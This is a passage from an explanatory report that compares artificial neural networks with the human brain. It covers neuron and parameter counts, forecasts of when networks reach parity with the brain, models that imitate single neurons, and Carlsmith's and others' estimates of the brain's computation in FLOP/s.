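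Total parameters are a better match for synapses than active parameters, which belong in comparisons of computation. A synapse exists whether or not a signal is passing through it, and inactive experts store what the model has learned, just as active ones do. But the total can mislead, because a developer can easily raise it by adding experts that the model seldom uses.

### The forecast of 2016

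The best-known forecast based on size is in *Deep Learning* (2016), a textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. They plotted the number of neurons in 20 artificial networks, from the perceptron of 1958 to an image classifier of 2014, and found that the number had doubled about every 2.4 years. Even the largest networks of the time had fewer neurons than a frog. They wrote that unless new technology sped up the growth, networks would not have as many neurons as the human brain "until at least the 2050s".

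They compared numbers of neurons because connections per neuron no longer seemed to be the obstacle, since some networks already had nearly as many as a cat. They also warned that biological neurons may do more than artificial ones, in which case the real gap would be larger.

The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Doubling every 2.4 years is 0.125 orders of magnitude a year, or a tenfold increase every eight years. The book's chart runs to 2056, which is 41 years after 2015:

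41 ÷ 2.4 = 17.1 doublings, a growth of about 140,000-fold

86 billion ÷ 140,000 ≈ 600,000 neurons in 2015

Starting from a million neurons instead would give 2054, and starting from 10 million would give 2046. A tenfold error in either the starting size or the brain's size moves the date by eight years.

The trend appears to have held up well. It predicts about 2.6 million neurons in 2020, when GPT-3 had 4.7 million units. For early 2026 it predicts about 15 million, between Kimi K2.5's 1.1 million active units and 47.3 million total units. Extending the trend from that total still gives parity in 2052.

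However, this check mixes two ways of counting. The chart includes the convolutional image classifier that Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues built in 2012, which they said had 650,000 neurons. Their figure counts a unit once for every position in the image where the network uses it. The trend's value of about 600,000 in 2015 suggests that the book used counts like this one.

A transformer also reuses its units for each token. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, so by Krizhevsky's method it had 9.7 billion neurons, a ninth as many as the brain. Kimi K2.5 can take in about 262,000 tokens and has 1.1 million active units for each one, so it has 290 billion neurons by the same method, more than three times as many as the brain. By this count, networks matched the brain's number of neurons about 30 years earlier than forecast.

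We could instead count each unit once in every network, which is closer to anatomy because a neuron is a single cell in a single place. By this count, the 2012 classifier has only about 10,600 units. Kimi K2.5 has 47.3 million, so the number has doubled every 13 months, and at that rate networks would match the brain's neuron count around 2038. Both methods give a date well before the 2050s when applied consistently, so the forecast looks accurate only if we count old networks one way and new ones the other.

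### Parameter counts since 2016

Most later comparisons use parameters, which developers report more often and which are less ambiguous to count. Epoch AI found that the parameter counts of language models grew by about seven orders of magnitude between 1950 and 2018, and then by another five in the four years to 2022. Parameter counts therefore doubled every 2.9 years until 2018, which is close to the textbook's figure for neurons, and every 2.9 months after that.

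*Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) lists many of the models from this surge. Google's T5 had 11 billion parameters in October 2019, and GPT-3 was 16 times larger seven months later. Google followed with two mixtures of experts, GShard with 600 billion parameters and then, in early 2021, Switch with 1.5 trillion. The amount of training text grew more slowly. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and Huawei trained its 200-billion-parameter PanGu-α on 317 billion a year later.

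Then developers turned to smaller models and more text. In March 2022 DeepMind presented Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher using the same training compute, a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times as much training text. Leading companies also stopped publishing their models' sizes, so later figures are often estimates. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, from 2023, had about 1.8 trillion parameters, while GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, had about 200 billion and 400 billion respectively.

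Sizes went back up in 2025, mostly through mixtures of experts. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters and that the company planned 6 trillion for Grok 5.

| Date | Model | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | T5 | 11 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Early 2021 | Switch | 1.5 trillion |
| December 2021 | Gopher | 280 billion |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 70 billion |
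| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion (estimate) |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 200 billion (estimate) |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 3 trillion |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion |

No single growth rate describes this table. In the middle of 2025, Grok 4 was still 33 times smaller than 10¹⁴ synapses, the lower estimate for the brain. A forecaster who extended the surge from GPT-3 in May 2020 would have expected networks to reach that size by the middle of 2022. The gap was 2.76 orders of magnitude, which would have taken 2.2 years to close at the surge's rate of 1.25 orders of magnitude a year. At the same rate, networks would have reached 10¹⁵ by the middle of 2023.

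Measuring growth over a longer period does not settle the rate either, because the result depends on which model the forecaster starts from. From T5 to Kimi K2.5, parameter counts doubled about every 12 months, and at that rate networks would reach 10¹⁴ parameters in 2032. From GPT-3 to Kimi K2.5, they doubled every 2.3 years, which gives 2041. From Switch to Kimi K2.5, they fell, so that trend gives no date. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Physical Foundation Models* that today's largest networks, with about 10¹² parameters, are at least a million times bigger than those of the late 1990s. That implies a doubling every 1.4 years or less, which gives 2035 at the latest.

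### How the unit changes the date

The choice of unit matters even more than the choice of rate. Every future date in the table below starts from Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and assumes that size doubles every 2.4 years, so only the quantities differ.

| Comparison | How many times larger the brain is | Date of parity |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters with neurons | already smaller | 2020, with GPT-3 |
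| Units, counted again for every token, with neurons | already smaller | by January 2026 |
| Total parameters with synapses | 100 to 1,000 | 2042 to 2050 |
| Total units with neurons | 1,800 | 2052 |
| Active parameters with synapses | 3,100 to 31,000 | 2054 to 2062 |
| Active units with neurons | 76,000 | 2065 |

The dates span 45 years. The comparisons vary in quality, and the one in the first row is a mistake because it compares neurons with parameters, which are connections. People still make this comparison. For example, the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that the large networks of 2022 had around 100 billion parameters, about as many as the brain has neurons, though it adds that neurons are much more complicated than artificial units.

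Comparing total parameters with synapses is the most defensible choice, since both are connections whose strength changes with learning. But it assumes that one parameter is equivalent to one synapse, which nobody has shown. It may also take many artificial units to do the work of one biological neuron, which would make all the forecast dates later.

### Expert performance in smaller networks

Predicting when neural networks will match the brain's size is useful only if size is related to performance. Wright and colleagues argue that it is. Since the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and its neurons are more complex than artificial ones, they think it reasonable to suppose that human-level intelligence needs 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps even 10¹⁸ or 10²¹. They offer this hypothesis as a reason to build hardware that could run such models, but say they don't know whether future AI will need models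 that large.

Results so far are evidence against the hypothesis for many kinds of expert work. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2.5 answered about 88% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions on which people with doctorates in the subject score about 70%. Kimi K2.5 has a hundredth as many connections as the brain, even by the lowest estimate of the brain's synapses. Mordecki writes that the largest networks have 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters and that models of this size already prove mathematicians' theorems.

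One reason may be that the whole brain is the wrong comparison for these tasks. Much of it handles seeing, hearing and moving a body, none of which a model has to do to answer science questions. Wright and colleagues could still be right about abilities that current models lack, such as doing a whole research job to a professional's standard. Nobody has yet tested this by training a network with 10¹⁴ parameters.

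Parameter counts aren't even a reliable way to tell which of two networks is more capable. Switch came out five years before Kimi K2.5 and had about 50% more parameters. But Google had trained Switch to fill in missing stretches of text, and it could not have done the scientific and programming work that people now give to Kimi K2.5.

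## Allow for what a single biological neuron can do

Comparing parameters with synapses assumes that a biological neuron does no more with its inputs than an artificial unit does. Neuroscientists have known for decades that some neurons do more. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that predicting the output of a pyramidal neuron, a large, branching cell common in the cortex, takes an artificial network of at least two layers. One layer corresponds to the dendrites and the other to the cell body. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how many artificial units or parameters are equivalent to one neuron.

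### A network that imitates one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for such a rate by training networks to predict a neuron's spikes. Nobody can yet record all the inputs and outputs of a living neuron, so they used a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. They sent random spikes to synapses all over its dendrites and recorded when it fired. For each millisecond, each network had to predict from the preceding input whether the neuron would fire.

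They scored the predictions by AUC, which is the probability that the network rated a spike as more likely in a randomly chosen millisecond when the neuron fired than in one when it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Simulated neuron | Network that fitted it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model that sums fading inputs and fires at a threshold | 1 unit | 0.997 |
| Layer 5 pyramidal cell without NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
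| Full layer 5 pyramidal cell | 7 layers of 128 units | 0.991 |

Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, proteins at the synapse that pass more current when the membrane around them is already excited. Without these receptors, a shallow network was enough. They let several inputs close together on one branch have a larger effect than the same inputs spread over the cell, and the effect lasts tens of milliseconds.

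The published paper, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. At 128 units per layer, that is 640 to 1,024 units, and Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* gives a figure of about 1,000 for one neuron. The article also describes the fit as 99% accurate, which is easy to misread because, if a neuron fires once a second, a network that never predicts a spike is right in 99.9% of milliseconds. An AUC of 0.991 indicates a good fit, but the network still misses some spikes and predicts others that don't occur.

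Beniaguev and his colleagues call their result an upper bound. They tried only two kinds of network, and training might have failed to find a smaller one that would do as well. The bound applies to their simulated neuron, though, and a real neuron may do things the simulation leaves out. London told Quanta Magazine that needing 1,000 units doesn't make a neuron exactly 1,000 times as complex as one unit.

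### The same neuron with far fewer parameters

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents a much smaller network, whose design started from the reason the earlier one was so large. The earlier network was convolutional and had no memory, so it needed a separate weight for every input at every recent millisecond. The simulated neuron has 1,278 inputs, so a first layer of 128 units that each look back 50 milliseconds would have 128 × 50 × 1,278 = 8.2 million weights.

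The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron instead keeps a set of internal numbers, its memories, which fade at different rates. Each millisecond,

new memory = e^(−1/τ) × old memory + update

where τ is the memory's timescale in milliseconds. With τ = 25, a memory keeps 96% of its value from one millisecond to the next and 37% after 25 milliseconds. A small network with one hidden layer calculates the updates from the inputs and the existing memories. In a variant called Branch-ELM, the model first adds up neighboring inputs, much as a branch of a dendrite might.

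All four networks below predict the simulated neuron's spikes about equally well.

| Network | Parameters | Parameters per input |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | about 10 million | 7,800 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 266,000 | 208 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 41 |
| Branch-ELM neuron | 8,104 | 6.3 |

The number of parameters fell by a factor of more than 1,200 for the same neuron, so most of the original 10 million parameters reflected a poor match between the convolutional network and the cell. But the cell does more than compute a weighted sum. Spieler and colleagues needed 10 to 20 memories for an accurate fit, and predictions got much worse when they removed the hidden layer.

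They also got a good fit with only 5,329 parameters. That version had 45 branches with 65 inputs each, so 2,925 of its parameters were weights on individual inputs (some inputs went to more than one branch). That left only about 2,400 for everything else the neuron does.

### Human neurons

These fits are all of a rat neuron, and human neurons may be harder to imitate. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues built a Functional Complexity Index to compare the two species in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, released as a preprint in January 2025 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. They kept the network at three layers of 128 units and measured how badly it fitted different neurons, whereas Beniaguev's team had enlarged the network until it fitted one neuron.

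They simulated 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells and adjusted the input so that each fired about once a second. Then they trained the network on each cell and converted its AUC into an index. *FCI neuron TCNs*, the team's release of its trained networks, gives the formula:

index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The denominator is 2. An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, 0.99 gives 0.5, and 0.9 gives 1, so a higher index means the neuron is harder to imitate.

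In the preprint, the human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22. By the formula, these averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the network ranked a pair of milliseconds wrongly about twice as often for a human cell as for a rat cell. The difference between the species is clear, but it can't be converted into a number of units or parameters. Aizenbud and colleagues note that the index depends on the network they chose, although the ranking of neurons stayed about the same when they tried networks with two or seven layers.

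The total surface area of the dendrites was the best single predictor of the index, accounting for 74% of its variance. The other main cause was the NMDA receptors, which the team modeled as responding more steeply to voltage in humans. The evidence on this second cause conflicts. Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022) found that human neurons generate fewer NMDA-dependent spikes than rodent neurons, which they attribute to human dendrites being wider.

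The study compared human neurons only with those of rats, so the university's announcement on AlphaGalileo overstates the result when it describes human neurons as more complex than those of "other mammals". The result is a reason to suspect that an exchange rate based on a rat neuron is too low for people, but it doesn't indicate by how much.

### More neurons or more complex ones

Imitating a neuron is different from finding out whether its complexity is useful. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, tested usefulness by building networks out of ELM neurons and training them on two tasks. One was to add two spoken digits, and the other was to predict the next character in text from Wikipedia. They fixed the total number of parameters, P, and varied how they spent it:

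P = N × (kₑ + k꜀)

N is the number of neurons, kₑ the number of internal parameters in each, and k꜀ the number of parameters for each neuron's connections.

Adding neurons and making them more complex both improved the networks when P was unlimited. When P was fixed, the best networks had a moderate number of moderately complex neurons, and networks with very simple neurons or very few neurons did badly. On the Wikipedia text, the best network at one value of P had 512 neurons with 15 memories each. When the researchers quadrupled P, the best network had 1,024 neurons with 25 memories each.

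They explain this with a formula for how much useful information a layer carries, in bits:

I = ½ × Σ log₂(1 + s × i^(−β)), summed over neurons i = 1 to N

Here s is the ratio of signal to noise in each neuron, which rises with kₑ up to a limit, and β measures how much the neurons duplicate one another. Suppose there is no duplication (β = 0), the budget is 1,200 parameters, each neuron spends 10 on connections, and s = kₑ/10. Then

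- 100 neurons with 2 internal parameters each carry 13 bits
- 40 neurons with 20 each carry 32 bits
- 10 neurons with 110 each carry 18 bits.

The simple neurons are too noisy, and the complex ones are too few.

This result gives some support to counting parameters instead of neurons. When a fixed number of parameters is divided in the best way between making neurons more complex and adding more neurons, moving a few from one use to the other makes almost no difference, so a parameter helps about as much in either use. If making neurons more complex helped far more than adding neurons, the best network would have had a few very large neurons. However, the main experiments used only ELM networks, which were tiny compared with current language models. They don't show that ELM neurons would outperform a transformer's simple units with the same number of parameters.

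### The argument for late dates

Some forecasters use the complexity of neurons to argue that human-level AI is much further away. The best-developed version is by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Earlier estimates, which counted about one operation each time a synapse carries a signal, had put the brain's computation at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make two corrections:

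- **Neuron complexity, a factor of 1,000:** Beniaguev and colleagues needed about 1,000 units to imitate one neuron.
- **Firing decisions, a factor of 100:** a neuron computes whether to fire about 100 times a second, even though it fires only about once.

Together these raise the estimate to between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP/s. These corrections cause nearly all of the cost problem in their forecast. They assume that a chip doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs $2.50 an hour, so running one AGI would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. Without the corrections, it would cost $2.50 to $25 an hour, which meets their target of $25.

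The first correction is the weaker one because it treats the size of one successful network as the neuron's complexity, although Beniaguev and colleagues called that size an upper bound. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also say the data came from neurons in a laboratory dish, but the data came from a simulation. The Branch-ELM neuron fits the same data with 6.3 parameters per input. Using 6.3 instead of 1,000 lowers Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate to between 6 × 10¹⁷ and 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

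The second correction is partly right. A program that simulates a neuron has to keep updating the neuron's internal state even when the neuron is silent. But it can skip any synapse that receives no spike, because that synapse adds nothing to the sum. The factor of 100 therefore applies to the processing inside the neuron and not to all of its synapses.

Even if we knew exactly how much computation it takes to imitate a biological neuron, we still wouldn't know how much AI needs. A computer has to do a huge number of operations to reproduce the voltage in every transistor of a pocket calculator, but it only has to do the sums to get the same answers. A neuron's exact response to random input may likewise contain a lot of detail that makes no difference to what a person thinks or does. Spieler and colleagues point out that neurons don't have to predict another neuron's output. ELSC's *In the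 Spotlight*, from the brain research center where Beniaguev's team worked, leaves it to future research to find out which of a neuron's capabilities the brain uses.

Existing models show how large the difference can be. Kimi K2.5 uses about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so generating 100 tokens a second would take 6.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is less than a ten-millionth of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, yet it is enough for the model to answer science questions at an expert level. The brain does much else, so this doesn't refute a high estimate of the brain's computation.

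Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that AGI might need much less computation than a brain, or much more. They give an 80% chance that the requirement is within a factor of 10,000 of their estimate. They put the chance that AGI becomes cheap enough to run at 16%. This is one of ten steps in their forecast, and they put the chance of all ten at 0.4%. If that step were certain, the total would rise only to 2.5%, so rejecting their argument about neurons is not enough to make their forecast optimistic.

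### A low and a high correction

We can apply the same exchange rates to the size comparison. The low correction uses Branch-ELM's 6.3 parameters per input, and the high one uses the convolutional network's 7,800. We calculate the dates from Kimi K2.5's trillion parameters in January 2026, again assuming that networks double in size every 2.4 years.

| Correction | Parameters equivalent to 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ synapses | Date of parity |
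|---|---|---|
| None | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 2042 to 2050 |
| Low, 6.3 per synapse | 6.3 × 10¹⁴ to 6.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2048 to 2056 |
| High, 7,800 per synapse | 7.8 × 10¹⁷ to 7.8 × 10¹⁸ | 2073 to 2081 |

The low correction delays parity by about six years, which is less than the eight-year uncertainty from the number of synapses. The high correction delays it by 31 years. If networks doubled in size every year, the delays would be 2.7 and 13 years.

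The 10 million parameters are for a whole neuron and already include the weights on all its inputs, so they should be divided by the number of inputs before being multiplied by 10¹⁴ synapses. Without that division, the result would be 10²¹ parameters, more than a thousand times too many even on the high correction. Multiplying parameters per neuron by 86 billion neurons avoids that mistake but treats the cerebellum's granule cells as if they were pyramidal cells.

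The low correction is the better starting point, because the smaller network imitates the simulated neuron just as well. It could be too low for human neurons, or because the simulation omits something. It could also be too high, because the brain may not depend on the exact timing of every spike.

Another reason to keep the correction small when comparing sizes is that neurons of the same type may be able to share parameters. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that learning changes only the weights on a neuron's inputs, and that the later layers of the imitating network stay fixed because they represent how that type of cell works. If so, a network could store those layers once for each type of neuron. It would still have to run them separately for each neuron, so complex neurons would add much more to the brain's computation than to the number of parameters needed to match it.

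## Estimate the computation the brain performs

Estimates of the brain's computing power range from about 10¹² FLOP/s to 10²¹ or more, a factor of at least a billion. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the most thorough attempt to narrow that range. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when AI might match people. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods, but warned that little of the evidence is conclusive.

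### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gives most weight to an estimate built up from the brain's own mechanisms. It starts with the spikes that arrive at synapses:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

- Low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³
- High: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷

Neurons fire less often on average than many people assume. Some can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used 100 or 200 as the average. But spikes use energy, and Carlsmith cites a calculation by Peter Lennie that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, and that a rate of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings from living brains often give higher rates, partly because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

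One FLOP per spike is enough if a spike only adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. This requires no multiplication, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The high figure of 100 FLOP includes modeling how a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, which one researcher estimated takes 40 FLOP, and leaves some room for other complications.

The neuron must also "decide" whether to fire. Carlsmith multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by the cost of three models of this step:

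| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Rectifier, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's simple spiking model, every millisecond | 10,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model of the currents through the cell's membrane, every 0.1 milliseconds | 1,000,000 | 10¹⁷ |

Three of the experts expected learning to roughly double the total. The brain also has slower or less precise signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, and Carlsmith guesses that these add little. He rounds the total to a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The agreement between the parts is weaker evidence than it looks, because he didn't estimate them independently. He started from one FLOP per spike and added a margin.

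Carlsmith's range could be too low. A program that updates every synapse once a millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, needs at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The convolutional network that Beniaguev and colleagues fitted to a single neuron needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or about 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. The much smaller Branch-ELM network, using each parameter once a millisecond, reduces the total to about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This is still 16 times the top of Carlsmith's range, though it treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell.

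The estimate could also be far too high. Carlsmith tried the same kind of counting on a V100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times a second, so one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually does about 10¹⁴, so someone who didn't know how it worked would overestimate its power by a factor of 200,000. Counting may overestimate the computation neurons do in a similar way. In local networks of thousands of neurons, activity seems to vary along only about ten dimensions, so a model of the group might be able to replace a model of each cell.

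Nobody can yet determine how much computation a nervous system performs by building a working copy, even of a small one. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions.

### Scaling up from the retina and visual cortex

We could avoid the question of which biological details matter by finding a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million ganglion cells carry its output to the brain. Moravec assumed that each reports on edges or motion in its patch of the visual field ten times a second. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations:

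10⁶ cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

The brain is roughly 100,000 times as heavy as the retina, so scaling by weight gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and up to a million times as many synapses, so Carlsmith gets 10¹² to 10¹⁵ by scaling the same starting point by those counts.

The retina also does more than detect edges and motion. It anticipates where a moving object is going, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. Neural networks that predict the spikes of real ganglion cells capture more of these functions, and Carlsmith estimates that they would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, which scales up to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. His retina estimate is at least 10,000 times Moravec's. Some of the difference must come from functions Moravec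 left out, but some comes from the harder task of reproducing a cell's spikes instead of just performing its function. Researchers had also made little effort to find the smallest network that would work.

For the visual cortex, Carlsmith starts with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. It needs 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people can recognize about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He then needs two more numbers: how much of the brain does this work, and how much larger the network would have to be to match human vision properly. His middle values are 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain and a factor of 100:

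10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ 0.0001 = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

With other values, the result ranges from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. That is close to the range from counting spikes, but Carlsmith admits that he largely made up both numbers. He also doubts that the share of the brain is meaningful, and compares it to the fraction of a horse's legs that a wheelbarrow automates. The visual cortex does much besides naming objects, and the same cells take part in several tasks.

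### A limit from energy

Landauer's principle, a result from physics, sets the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At the brain's 310 kelvin, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. On its 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, the brain can erase at most

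20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

An ordinary 8-bit FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least 8 bits. A perfect computer with the brain's power supply could therefore perform at most about 9 × 10²⁰ 8-bit FLOP per second. Existing designs for multiplying circuits erase about 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the limit to around 10¹⁹ per second.

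The energy needed to erase a bit doesn't strictly limit the FLOP/s needed to match a brain, because nobody knows whether the brain does anything like a FLOP. In principle, a computer can also do long calculations with very few erasures if every step can be run backwards. To get a limit, we have to assume that the brain gets no more than about one FLOP's worth of useful work from the energy needed to erase a bit.

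The evidence for that assumption is good, because the brain's parts use far more energy than the Landauer limit. A typical spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for one bit. The brain is fueled by a molecule called ATP and uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ of these molecules a second. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. If so, 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. Some experts disagreed, and one thought that the brain might contain nearly reversible processes that nobody has found yet.

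### Counting messages

A computer's processors are idle if data can't reach them, so engineers try to keep computing power and communication in balance. If the brain has a similar balance, how much it communicates internally is some evidence of how much it computes.

*A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) presents an AI Impacts estimate in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can follow the links in a large random network. In the brain, the links are synapses, and a spike that crosses one counts as a traversal. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the brain performs 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The best supercomputer on this test in 2015, Sequoia, reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, so by this estimate the brain was between slightly slower and 28 times faster.

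AI Impacts also found that leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, according to Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). At that ratio, the brain's TEPS estimate converts to 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This estimate is not independent of the spike count, because it multiplies nearly the same synapses by nearly the same firing rates. The difference is that it allows 500 to 600 FLOP per spike instead of 1 to 100, and the larger number comes from how people build supercomputers.

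Christiano's version of the argument gives a much lower answer. He roughly estimated that the brain moves 10¹¹ bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. A V100 moves 10 times as much data to and from its memory as the brain moves between nearby neurons, and 300 times as much to other chips as the brain moves over long distances. If the V100 is at least as far ahead in computing power, the brain does no more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But the V100 has far less memory than the brain, so including memory in the comparison would weaken this conclusion. Carlsmith did not check either estimate and gives them little weight.

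### Enough, required and equivalent

Carlsmith concludes that it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at under 10%. The chance that more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is required could still be almost 50%. He also says that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored low estimates.

He explains the word "enough" with a bridge. If the one bridge over a river contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to build another like it, but a better design might need far fewer. The brain is likewise one example of a system that can do these tasks. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes a huge number of spikes, while a computer does it with a single operation. It is therefore much easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than that it is required.

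No single number of FLOP/s is equivalent to the brain, because the number depends on what the machine is required to do. A machine that has to work like a brain may need more FLOP/s than one that only has to get the same results. A machine that present training methods can produce may need even more.

Later writers often drop these distinctions and use one number as a unit. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) converts the world's computing power into "brain-equivalents" of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's best guess, but warns that the unit is only a rough measure. Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague, used his analysis to study how much compute it would take to train advanced AI. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) mostly counts AI systems by the roles they fill, such as assistant or virtual friend, and points out that counting operations only helps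 if we know what different numbers of them mean.

### The case for 10²¹

Tim Dettmers argued in a 2015 blog post that the brain does at least 10²¹ FLOP/s. He thought earlier estimates ignored recent discoveries, especially spikes that start in the dendrites and change how a neuron combines its inputs. He modeled each neuron as a small convolutional network, and set the size of its filter by multiplying the number of dendrites, the number of their branches and five time steps. A granule cell in the cerebellum has a filter of 3 × 4 × 5, or 60 numbers. A Purkinje cell, the cerebellum's largest kind of neuron, has one of 10 × 1,000 × 5, or 50,000.

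The total came to 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, almost all of it in the cerebellum. Dettmers called this a lower bound because it leaves out learning, proteins, genes and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells).

There are good reasons to doubt the figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith estimates that the cerebellum uses less than a tenth of the brain's energy, which would be odd if it did nearly all the computation. Some people born without a cerebellum reportedly had only mildly affected intelligence, although others had severe problems. The figure would also require each molecule of ATP to power about five operations, while Christiano thought that one operation needs at least ten molecules.

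Dettmers's choice of method also raises the estimate. He chose convolution because it lets a network learn useful parameters, but he notes that brain simulations use a technique that needs much less computation and is accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. His reason may be a good one for building AI with convolution, but it doesn't show that the brain performs that much computation.

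He compared his figure with Tianhe-2, then the fastest supercomputer, which did 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on a test meant to resemble practical work. The gap is about 21 doublings:

log₂(1.075 × 10²¹ ÷ 0.58 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 21

A supercomputer would match the brain's computation in 2053 if computing power doubled every 1.8 years, or in 2078 if it doubled every three years. Dettmers also gives 2037 as the date implied by Moore's law, the trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But matching the brain by 2037 would require 21 doublings, or almost one a year, which is much faster than Moore's law. He thought 2078 or later was the most realistic date because memory and network connections were improving more slowly than processors.

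### Comparison with a chip of 2026

Sharma gives the peak speed of Rubin, Nvidia's new AI chip for 2026, as about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That speed is for 4-bit numbers, many of them zeros that the chip can skip, but Carlsmith guessed that modeling a synapse would take about 8 bits. Sharma assumes that AI hardware does about 10¹² FLOP per joule in real work. A Rubin chip draws about 2,000 watts, so a more realistic speed is 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The table shows how many Rubin chips would be needed to match each estimate of the brain's computation.

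| Estimate | FLOP/s | Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, from Moravec's figure | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | less than 1 |
| Carlsmith's best guess | 10¹⁵ | half of 1 |
| Counting spikes | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | less than 1 to 50 |
| Visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | less than 1 to 150 |
| AI Impacts, from TEPS | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 5 to 150 |
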